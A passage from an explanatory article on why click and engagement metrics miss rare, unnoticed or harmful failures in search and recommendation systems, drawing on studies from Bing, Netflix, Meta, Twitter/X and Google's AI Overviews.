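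Such an analysis used to take a Wayfair data scientist up to 80 hours. An automated tool now does it in under 20 minutes, so time is no longer much of a reason to skip it.

Analysts also have to decide how much of an affected person's activity to keep. Deng and Hu distinguish between keeping only the sessions in which the feature appeared and keeping everything a user did after first meeting it. The narrower analysis is more sensitive, but it would miss someone who had one terrible search and then came back less often, so the wider one is safer for severe failures.

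In either version, analysts have to identify the matching people in the control group. At Wayfair, both groups had a reviews section, so the analysts could use the same scrolling event for both. With a new ranking model, analysts have to work out which users would have seen different results under the other model. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* describes finding every such case as "prohibitively expensive" and proposes checking a sample instead.

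Even a complete list of affected users may be too broad to show who was affected most. A triggered analysis of the 2011 Bing experiment would have kept nearly every user, and the researchers relied on human grades to find the worst-affected ones.

Airbnb has also reduced noise by comparing what two rankers return for the same search. The method, described in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025), needs much less traffic than an A/B test to reach its target minimum detectable effect. Across 30 experiments, its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the results of later A/B tests. The method can detect smaller effects, but it still averages over searches, so a gain on common searches can outweigh a severe failure on rare ones.

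### Netflix's corrections for exposure

Clicks also depend on where a system puts an item. A good film in a bad position gets few clicks, so a low click rate could mean that the film is poor or that the recommender has failed. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix distinguishes these two causes.

Netflix deliberately varies some of its recommendations and records the probability of choosing each one. Analysts then divide each response by that probability, so a response to a title that had a 10% chance of appearing counts ten times, and one to a title that had a 50% chance counts twice. This corrects for the system showing some titles far more than others.

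The framework uses these weights to estimate incrementality, the engagement Netflix would lose if it removed an item and the recommender substituted its next-best choice. For a whole recommendation pipeline, this is the product of two numbers:

incrementality = irreplaceability × universality

Irreplaceability is the engagement an item adds when it is eligible to appear, and universality is the probability that it is eligible. They correspond closely to d and p in the dilution formula. A niche row of titles that adds 2 units of engagement for 5% of visits and a broad row that adds 0.2 units for 50% both add an average of 0.1 units per visit. Reporting the two factors separately shows the niche row's larger effect on the visits where it is eligible.

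To check the method, Netflix removed rows from its home page in 11 A/B tests and measured how much engagement fell. The method's estimates explained 82% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.82). This is strong agreement on the value of rows, but the tests did not check whether the method detects failures.

The closest thing to a test on failures is a single case at Netflix, which was monitoring the incrementality of individual titles when one title's score suddenly dipped while similar titles stayed fairly stable. Netflix found that the recommender had misattributed some of that title's positive labels, the training examples that record a good response from viewers. This is good evidence that engagement data can reveal narrow failures, since a measure built entirely on engagement exposed a defect affecting one title in a large catalogue. The case is better documented than the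 Target cases in one respect, because Guo and colleagues publish a chart of the metric.

They don't report how much the error affected viewers, or how many other dips were false alarms. The case was also favourable because a title is an obvious unit to track and can be compared with similar titles. Netflix required at least 100 observations of each row when estimating its value. A home page supplies that many quickly, but an obscure query may not in a year.

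### Too many slices, and the ones nobody lists

A search engine that tracks 50 countries, 20 topics and 3 types of device has 3,000 combinations to check. At the usual 5% threshold, about 150 of them would show a statistically significant change at every check even if nothing had changed. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to find such differences reliably by hand, and Microsoft's system scans every experiment for them automatically.

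The Bonferroni correction removes most chance alarms by dividing the significance threshold by the number of slices tested. In the running example, this raises the number of queries needed inside the slice from about 30 per arm to about 90. Severe failures can therefore still be detected, as long as their slice is among those tested. Smaller drops are more likely to be missed, because they already needed large samples. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (Xie, Chen and Shi, 2018) takes a less strict approach and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices.

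Many false alarms have causes other than chance. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Meta system that looks for wasted computing power and relies on the same arithmetic as the slice test. If a subroutine accounts for 0.1% of a service's total processor use, a 5% rise inside it raises the total by only 0.005%. The system follows about 800,000 series of measurements. The paper reports that standard methods for detecting changes would be wrong 99.7% of the time in that environment, because server failures, maintenance and shifts in traffic all produce brief jumps. About a third of the apparent regressions in single subroutines came from engineers moving code from one subroutine to another.

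Users can move between slices in the same way. Bing once tested a new ranking algorithm and split users by whether they had seen "deeplinks", extra links beneath some results. Sessions per user rose significantly in both groups but not in the two combined. The new ranking had shown deeplinks to fewer people. Those who switched groups were less active than the average user in the group they left and more active than the average user in the group they joined, so both averages rose. For example, if one group has three users with 10, 10 and 4 sessions and the other has two users with 2 each, moving the user with 4 sessions raises the first average from 8 to 10 and the second from 2 to 2.67, though nobody has searched more. Dmitriev and colleagues advise checking whether the treatment has changed the size of each slice, and ignoring the slice's results if it has.

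False alarms matter because people stop responding to them. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some automatic checks on new software covered groups so small that their results crossed the threshold at random. Engineers who saw mostly false alarms stopped investigating. A year of work on the checks reduced the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, so a company that invests in the problem can manage it.

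Choosing in advance which slices to monitor is harder. At Target, one faulty slice was long-tail items in certain categories in one placement, and the other was everything from the backfill source. A dashboard could have covered both only if someone had thought to divide the data that way before the failure.

Software can search for slices that nobody has named. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) evaluates algorithms that look for coherent groups of images on which a classifier makes unusually many errors. These algorithms need correct labels, so someone must already have judged the right answer for each image. Their output can also mislead. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) reports that a model that does badly on the group an algorithm finds often does no worse than usual on all the examples that fit the group's description. For instance, an algorithm might group together a dozen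 bad results for children's books even though the system handles children's books well overall.

Rarity is a problem for quality audits too, because an audit can only find failures in a slice if it samples that slice. But auditors don't need to know the slice's boundaries in advance. A judge who sees a horror novel recommended with a board book can tell from that one example that something is wrong, and can then look for what the bad examples have in common. An analyst working from clicks needs many examples from the same slice to see a pattern, because a single search without a click could mean almost anything.

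## Why clicks say little about quality that users cannot see

More traffic makes a rare failure easier to detect only if the people who encounter it behave differently from everyone else, and often they don't. People choose a search result from its title and a few lines of text, and they tend to assume the search engine has ranked the best one first. If the page gives them a wrong answer that looks right, they leave satisfied.

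### Clicks on the top result

Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eye movements of Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is (*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, 2005). The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more often. Either Google's first result was usually better, or the students clicked it because it was first.

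To find out which, the researchers ran a second round and secretly altered the results page. One group saw Google's normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw all ten in reverse. None of the students suspected anything. Judges separately ranked the results by how promising they looked. This table combines the normal and swapped groups and counts the searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results:

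| | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
|---|---|---|
| Judges preferred the first | 34 | 2 |
| Judges had no preference | 20 | 4 |
| Judges preferred the second | 15 | 9 |

The result that the judges preferred got 94% of these clicks when it was first and only 38% when it was second. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, the tendency to click a result because the search engine has ranked it highly, even after looking at a better one. Trust bias contributes to position bias, the broader tendency for results near the top to get more clicks whatever their quality. Position bias also arises because people don't look at most of the lower results. Only the first five or six fitted on the students' screens, and attention dropped sharply below that.

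A ranker that puts a worse result first therefore still gets many of the clicks it would have got with a better one there. The judges preferred the second result in 56 searches, including those where the student clicked both results or neither. The students clicked the worse, first result in 34% of these searches and the better, second result in 23%. A search engine that reordered its results by click-through rate would leave the worse one on top, where it would keep getting clicks.

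Relevance still affected what the students clicked. When the judges preferred the first result, students clicked it in 56% of searches. Students who saw the reversed list read more of it and clicked lower down, at an average position of 4.03 instead of 2.66, but the results they clicked were less relevant. Joachims and colleagues call this effect quality bias. People choose from the results they are shown, so a click on a page of poor results is weaker evidence of relevance than a click on a page of good ones.

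These results come from five or six students per group, each of whom did several searches. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) appears to describe the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds that students with the worse rankings looked harder but still did less well at the tasks.

Independent evidence for trust bias is weaker. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). When they reversed the list, about half of the first clicks went to Google's original top result, now at the bottom of the page. Position still affected clicks, but relevance affected them much more. Most of the students were studying library science or a similar subject, so they were probably better than average at judging results. They also graded the results themselves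 after searching. The researchers consider this an advantage, but people may give higher grades to results they have already chosen. Trust bias is probably real, and its size seems to depend a good deal on who is searching.

The two experiments also differed in whether a bad page got more or fewer clicks. Reversing the list cut clicks per query from 0.80 to 0.64 at Cornell. In Germany the average rose from 1.4 to 2.1, but that difference was not statistically significant.

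### Comparing two rankings in one list

Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008), in *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?*, tested whether click counts could reveal a worse ranking. They used the search engine of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, and made its ranking worse on purpose, so they knew in advance which version was better. In one series they swapped two of the top results with lower ones, then four. In another they removed the ranker's weights for parts of a document such as the title, then also shuffled the top results.

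The researchers computed eight metrics for each version, including clicks per query, the share of searches without a click and how often people rephrased a query. None reliably ranked the versions correctly. The archive had little traffic compared with a commercial search engine, so a larger test might have done better, as the 2011 Bing experiment did.

Interleaving gave the researchers the right order with the same modest traffic. It mixes two rankings into one list and counts which ranking's results people click. In team-draft interleaving, the rankers take turns adding results. A coin toss decides which goes first in each round, and each adds its highest-ranked result that isn't already in the list. Suppose ranker A's order is *a, b, c* and ranker B's is *b, d, a*. If A goes first in round one, it adds *a* and B adds *b*. If B goes first in round two, it adds *d* and A adds *c*. The user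 sees *a, b, d, c* and clicks *d*, which counts as a click for B. Over many searches, the better ranker should collect more clicks.

Interleaving deals with position bias by giving both rankers the same chance of filling the top place. It also removes much of the noise from some people clicking more than others, since each person chooses between the two rankings at the same moment. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports that a version of the method was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests across 10 experiments. Airbnb's comparisons of two rankers on the same search similarly reduce the traffic a test needs.

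Joachims and colleagues had already found that clicks are better evidence when treated as comparisons between results. Someone who skips the first two results and clicks the third probably thought the third looked better. In the first round at Cornell, preferences inferred this way agreed with a judge's preference 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. But this method gives no preference when someone just clicks the top result, which is the usual case and the one where a failure at the top does the most harm.

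Interleaving is limited in a different way, because it compares rankers by counting clicks, which don't reflect quality that users cannot see. *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (2012) classes it as a method based on implicit user feedback. Suppose one ranker puts the official passport office first and the other puts a fraudulent passport service first, with an equally convincing title. Users will split their clicks about evenly, so the test will show a tie, and a larger sample would not reveal the fraud.

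### What people know when they click

People see a result's title and snippet (the short extract beneath it) before they see the page, and some titles make the page look better than it is. *Beyond position bias* (2010) reports experiments on Google in which results with more attractive titles drew clicks that their relevance didn't explain. In medical searches, fear can have a similar effect. *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search* reports that a model predicted clicks better when it accounted for potentially alarming content in the results' text, and suggests giving clicks on such results less weight in ranking. Someone with a headache may click on "brain tumour" instead of "tension headache" because they are worried, even if the tumour page is no more useful.

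Titles and snippets are a fairly good guide to a page's relevance. In the second round at Cornell, preferences inferred from clicks matched judges' opinions of the titles and snippets 83% of the time and their opinions of the full pages 78% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. But the judges were grading relevance, not whether the pages were true.

Suppose a parent searches for the right dose of a painkiller for a small child, and the top result gives the dose for a much older one. The parent reads the page for a minute, closes the browser and measures out the medicine. A correct page would have produced the same query, click and reading time. A page that wrongly describes a pension withdrawal as tax-free would satisfy its reader in the same way. Readers can usually tell whether a page is clear and on the right subject, but they often can't tell whether the answer is right,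 since they searched because they didn't know it.

### Searches without a click

Researchers use the term "good abandonment" for a search that ends without a click because the results page has already answered the question, such as what time it is in Tokyo. A click log records this search the same way as one where the user looks through useless results and gives up. Microsoft's judges had recordings of whole sessions to help them tell the two apart.

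AI-written summaries at the top of the page give people more reason to leave without clicking. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* covers 68,879 searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025, and 18% of those searches produced a summary. People clicked a source inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

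These figures don't show that the summaries caused the difference. A summary appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words, and questions may attract fewer clicks even without a summary. For that reason, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which uses similar panel data, makes no causal claim. Pew repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different page from the one Pew recorded. "Ending a session" meant leaving the browser for at least five seconds, which people do for many reasons.

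A randomised experiment has since provided causal evidence. Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University describe it in the online economics publication ProMarket. In early 2026 they recruited more than 1,000 people to install a browser extension that hid Google's AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group for two weeks. When an overview appeared, clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8% and searches without any click rose by 34.5%. People searched just as often and clicked just as many ads.

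In the experiment, people didn't search less, and according to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks*, the overviews did not improve their experience of search. These results give little support to a team that treats clicks as a measure of quality and concludes that the overviews badly damaged the search engine, or to one that counts every search without a click as good abandonment and concludes that they greatly improved it.

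The ambiguity now affects most searches. As many as 68% of US Google searches between January and April 2026 ended without a click to a public website, according to an analysis by the research firm SparkToro cited in UCLA Anderson Review.

None of these measurements shows whether the summaries were correct. That requires checking the answers themselves. Pew's 1% figure suggests that users seldom do this by opening the cited sources, although it counts only the first three links in each summary and people can check an answer elsewhere. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that the overviews reach over 2 billion people, and that some of them may not realise AI wrote the answers.

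### Dwell time, repeated searches and return visits

Because clicks are ambiguous, search companies also look at what people do next. People should leave a bad page quickly, search again or stop coming back. In the 2011 Bing experiment, the share of queries followed by a 30-second visit fell as soon as the ranking got worse, which supports part of this. Research on reading time is more mixed. Joachims and colleagues cite two studies in which people spent longer on news stories or web pages that interested them. They also cite a study of search tasks by Kelly and Belkin, in which reading time varied so much between people and tasks that it didn't indicate relevance.

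Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would miss the wrong dose, because the parent spends as long on the page as on a correct one and has no reason to search again. An accurate page might even score worse, because if it explains that the dose depends on the child's weight and the strength of the medicine, the parent may have to look up both, which adds searches to the log.

Return visits can reflect what happens to users both during and after a search, but only if users notice it. People in the 2011 experiment came back less often after failures they could easily notice, such as getting the wrong Yahoo page. The parent who believes the wrong dose hasn't noticed a failure, so they have no reason to switch search engines.

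Combining these signals in a model helps when one is wrong for reasons that don't affect the others, such as when a slow reader spends a long time on a useless page but then searches again. It doesn't help with a convincing false answer, which makes all three signals wrong at once because they all depend on whether the user believes the search succeeded.

### Failures that users discover later or never

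Users discover some failures only after a delay. A person who calls a fake bank helpline finds out when the money is gone, and one who trusts a page about tax-free pensions may find out when the tax bill arrives a year later. A two-week A/B test would be over by then. The victim may also blame the bank or the website and keep using the same search engine.

A company can recover some of the information missing from clicks by collecting data on what happens later. A shop can link returns and refunds to the searches that led to them, and a search engine can ask people to report fraud and trace the reports to particular results. These signals arrive slowly and miss everyone who doesn't complain.

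Some failures never show up in engagement data, however long a test runs, because users never learn anything that would make them behave differently. Someone who reads that a supplement works as well as their prescribed drug, and then gets sicker, may blame the illness. A job seeker who doesn't know that the best vacancy was on the fifth page of results won't complain about missing it.

A pharmacist who lands on the page about painkillers will see the mistake and leave, but the behaviour of readers who don't see it will dilute that signal. If one reader in fifty knows the right dose and goes straight back to the results, the page's rate of quick returns rises by at most two percentage points, and slow loading could raise it just as much. People who know the answer also have less reason to search for it. Quick returns could still help a company decide which pages to check first.

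Whether someone can notice a failure depends on what they know, and this applies to judges as well as users. A judge who only read the dose page would probably pass it. To catch the error, the judge has to compare the page with something the parent didn't have, such as the leaflet that comes with the medicine.

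## When people engage with content they do not value

The parent who trusts the wrong dose doesn't know the page is wrong, but people also click on and watch things they know aren't worth their time. A revealed preference is what someone's choices imply they want, and a stated preference is what they say they want or value when asked. A feed that ranks by predicted engagement relies on revealed preferences, so it serves people well only if they mostly choose what they value.

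### How longer sessions can be worth less

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who finds an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or ate them without thinking and now hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

Their mathematical model divides a user into impulse ("system 1") and considered judgement ("system 2"). The user goes through a feed one item at a time. After each item, considered judgement wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to the user. But each item also has a probability p of triggering the impulse to see one more, and then the user stays regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. If a wanted item is worth v on average,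 and the time an item takes would be worth W elsewhere, the expected results are:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wants and the second covers the extra ones. The user also relies on considered judgement to decide whether to open the app. If the net value would be negative, the user stays away and session length drops to zero.

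This table uses invented numbers, with W = 1:

| Feed | v | q | p | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More that people want | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Very moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the changes double the session length from 5 items to 10. One also doubles the net value and the other two halve it, but all three would get the same result in an A/B test that measured only session length. The padded feed involves no impulse, and is like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

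The last two rows show why engagement can keep rising until it collapses. As the feed's moreishness increases, sessions get longer but less valuable to the user, until the user quits "cold turkey". When only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user a net value of exactly zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, maximising engagement is nearly optimal for users when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. In other cases it can fail users even though the platform is trying to make them happy. The model contains no data, so it can't show how often real feeds resemble those cases. It also assumes that a person's considered judgement reflects what they really want.

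A platform could look for signs of which row it is in. Longer sessions and fewer people opening the app would together suggest moreishness. Many people leaving as soon as they see a prompt to take a break would also suggest it, because the prompt interrupts the impulse to continue. The platform could also ask people how they felt after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching.

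### The Twitter audit

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested for a gap between what people engage with and what they value in real feeds. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and the journal PNAS Nexus published the audit in 2025.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited participants through CloudResearch Connect, a site for paid online work. Participants had to be adults in the United States who used the Chrome browser, visited Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked timeline while hiding the page so they couldn't read it yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts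 the person followed. On average, the two lists had 2.35 tweets in common.

Participants then answered questions about all these tweets, in random order. They rated how angry, anxious, happy or sad each tweet's author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If they said a tweet concerned a political or social issue, they also placed it between far left and far right, and said whether it expressed hostility towards the opposing side and how it changed their feelings about people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it (yes, no or indifferent).

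Of 2,504 sign-ups, 1,730 produced usable responses. These came from 806 people, since each could take part up to four times. The table compares the engagement-ranked timeline with the chronological one, in standard deviations of each outcome in the chronological timeline:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
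| Hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

All these differences remain statistically significant after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. Engagement ranking also made readers slightly happier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to raise happiness and lower anger, sadness and anxiety, because they thought a platform would want people to leave in a good mood. The results for the tweets' content were similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets, so partisan misreading probably doesn't explain them.

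The differences are modest in absolute terms. The average rating for authors' anger rose from 0.35 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). The share of tweets expressing hostility towards the other side rose from 8.5% to 11.6%. The average answer to the preference question for political tweets, scored from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes", fell from 0.52 to 0.47. People still wanted most of the political tweets that engagement ranking gave them, but they wanted them a little less than the ones they would have seen in date order.

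Across all tweets, engagement ranking did slightly better on stated preference, but this gain was small compared with its effect on use. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that users Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. The extra reading might be worth a lot if users welcome each tweet about as much as before, or it might mostly reflect an impulse to see one more. Ratings of individual tweets can't show which is true, and nobody asked participants how long they wanted to spend on Twitter.

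The participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more of them were Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). Rating about 20 tweets in a row also differs from scrolling past them. And the algorithm influences even the chronological timeline, since people often follow accounts it has shown them.

### Ranking by what people say they want

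In an exploratory analysis outside the registered plan, Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets than the engagement-ranked one.

But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The timeline also had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. A feed built this way could be more pleasant while reinforcing the views people already hold. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this timeline and the engagement-ranked one.

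The pool contained only about 20 tweets per person, and engagement ranking had chosen half of them, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. With only three possible answers, many tweets also tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. A platform that ranks by stated preference therefore still has to make other choices about what to show.

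### Likes, reposts and replies

Later evidence from the same platform, now called X, suggests that some kinds of engagement fit people's values much better than others. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 US users in September and October 2024. They asked about participants' basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal freedom, and used a language model to identify which of 19 values each post expressed.

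The posts from accounts people followed fitted their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm favoured when choosing among those posts correlated negatively with the user's own (−0.15 on average). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

The researchers then looked at what people did in the next 24 hours. This table shows how well each kind of engagement matched the user's stated values:

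| Engagement | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to argue. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users reply to posts that offend their values and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. The explanation is plausible, but they haven't tested it causally, and the data on replies are limited. The analysis covers 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies.

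### News feeds that young adults built

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked young adults to build a feed themselves. Their final sample was 20 Americans aged 19 to 24, half of them women, recruited online in October and December 2024.

Participants first scrolled for one minute through eight real Facebook posts, interacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal news feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but had not engaged significantly more with such posts while scrolling.

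In an interview, each participant chose one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Participants said what values should guide that user's feed, then selected and ordered posts from a set of 15. The researchers compared each participant's feed with one that sorted the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. They measured similarity with rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top of the list.

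The participants' feeds resembled the engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did (Cohen's d = −0.67, a medium-sized difference; p = 0.01). If the participants had ignored engagement, their feeds should have matched that feed about as closely as a random feed would, so the weaker match means they tended to leave out popular posts or move them down. Their top choices also came from more trustworthy sources, according to ratings by NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites.

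This is weak evidence about feeds in general. Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who showed no gap between coins and engagement, so the study can't show how common the gap is. Participants curated for someone else, after an interviewer had asked them about values. They chose from posts that the researchers had picked to contrast good sources with bad ones, and the comparison feed wasn't personalised as a real one would be.

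Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement-based one. Two did so on purpose, reasoning like a company that wanted to hold people's attention. The other two wanted a trustworthy and educational feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable. Asking people what kind of feed they want therefore doesn't help much when they can't tell which content belongs in it.

Unlike Milli and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found no sign of an echo chamber. The participants' feeds mixed political views about as much as the engagement feed did. Both results can be true, because recommending opposing views to a fictional stranger is easier than welcoming them in one's own feed.

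### What platforms learned from their own surveys

At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, five of the seven platforms said they already surveyed users about individual items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Only a small fraction of views lead to a survey, so platforms train models to predict the answers for the rest. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation (0.2² = 0.04). The predictions can still be useful when averaged over many posts, but a single prediction is a weak indication of how one person will feel about one post.

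Changes to ranking can alter how often people report particular experiences, but they seldom change overall satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. A team that waits for broad surveys to show a fall in satisfaction may therefore miss a change that questions about individual posts would reveal.

Many of the workshop participants reported that content with higher predicted engagement tended to be lower in quality, especially on politics and health. In an internal Facebook analysis from 2020, the posts with the widest reach were more likely than average to be ones users called "bad for the world". Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

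The relationship between engagement and quality is hard to measure from the posts people see. Suppose a feed shows a post only if its engagement and quality scores add up to at least 10. A post with an engagement score of 2 then needs a quality score of 8 to appear, while one with an engagement score of 9 needs only 1. Engagement and quality would look negatively correlated among the posts shown even if they were unrelated in the full collection. The participants thought the negative relationship was real, but much of their evidence is private.

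Removing engagement ranking doesn't necessarily raise quality either. In 2020 experiments, a mostly chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. It also increased views of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The normal feeds ranked content using both predicted engagement and measures of quality, and the chronological feeds lost much of the benefit of both.

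### Meta's Retentive Relevance

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried to find a survey question that also predicts whether people come back. In *Retentive Relevance*, a paper for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media research, they asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They showed the question after randomly chosen videos in a recommendation feed, including skipped ones, and collected 63,708 responses in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

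The researchers compared it with two existing questions, whether the video was worth the person's time and how well it matched their interests. They trained a model to predict whether each person would return to watch videos the next day, using past activity, same-day activity and other data, and then added the answers to one question at a time:

| Information in the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
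|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. The improvement is large for one answer about one video, but the comparison favours that question because it asks about almost exactly what the model predicts. People who already plan to open the app tomorrow may say "likely" whatever they have just watched.

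The test also judges a survey by retention, itself an engagement metric. If someone says that a video wasn't worth their time but opens the app again the next day, their answer is treated as uninformative, even though a survey of stated preferences should reveal this gap between what people value and what they do. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, retention is a better check than session length because people use considered judgement to decide whether to visit. That advantage disappears if people open the app out of habit.

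Meta then trained a simpler model to predict the survey answer for any user and video. The ranking system moved a video up when the model was confident of a positive answer and down when a negative one seemed likely. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, and the like rate rose by 0.169%. Skips fell by 0.188%, reported content by 1.36% and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%. (The paper calls these percentage points, but sessions per user isn't a percentage, so they are presumably relative changes.)

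The gain in sessions is tiny and barely larger than its margin of error. The fall in complaints is much clearer, so it is better evidence that users got something they preferred. However, the model's inputs included signs of negative feedback. A ranker that used those signs without any survey might also have reduced complaints, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a 14-day test don't show whether users benefit in the long run.

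### Objections to asking people

Survey answers can be aspirational. Someone may ask for documentaries but watch comedy every evening and be quite happy with it. Kim and colleagues used fictional users partly because people give answers that make them look good, but this makes the study less direct evidence of what real people want. A better reason to take survey answers seriously is that stated preferences and quality scores sometimes predict later behaviour. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that using both in ranking can increase long-term retention, which would be surprising if people answered only to look good.

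The people who answer a survey may also differ from those who ignore it. Suppose 60% of viewers think a video was worth their time, and 10% of them answer the survey, compared with 5% of the others. Then 75% of the answers will be positive. Meta gave more weight to answers from groups of users who seldom respond, defined by characteristics such as age, region and activity. This corrects for differences between those groups, but not for any tendency of satisfied people to answer more often than dissatisfied people of the same age, region and activity.

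Clicks and other engagement also carry information about what people want. On X, likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Workshop participants generally found that deliberate actions, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, were more valuable for retention than passive ones. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small survey to find where the much larger engagement dataset is misleading. If engagement and satisfaction rise together for science videos but diverge for celebrity gossip, a platform can keep ranking science videos by engagement and rely on it less for gossip.

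Like clicks, surveys miss any failure that the person hasn't noticed, such as the wrong dose, even if they ask about harmful experiences.

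## Counting harmful views and asking users about harm

A reviewer with a written policy can recognise a harmful post even when the person who saw it noticed nothing wrong. Social media companies rely on such reviewers to estimate the prevalence of posts that break a given rule. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explains that the company counts views instead of posts because hate speech that people see a million times in 10 minutes is far worse than hate speech they see 10 times in 30 minutes. Facebook (2021) called prevalence "the most important metric".

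### From a sample of views to a percentage

Facebook's parent company, Meta, records a view when a post appears on someone's screen. Reviewers check a sample of these views for posts that break Meta's rules, and the company uses the results to estimate the share of all views that are of such posts. Meta's *Prevalence* gives an example in which the estimate for nudity is 0.18% to 0.20% of views, with a 95% confidence interval as the range.

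For some rules, Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find violations. Even so, reviewers may find so few that Meta can publish only an upper limit, such as "no more than 0.04% of views" for terrorist propaganda. A simple random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would justify that limit, but the true figure could be anywhere below it.

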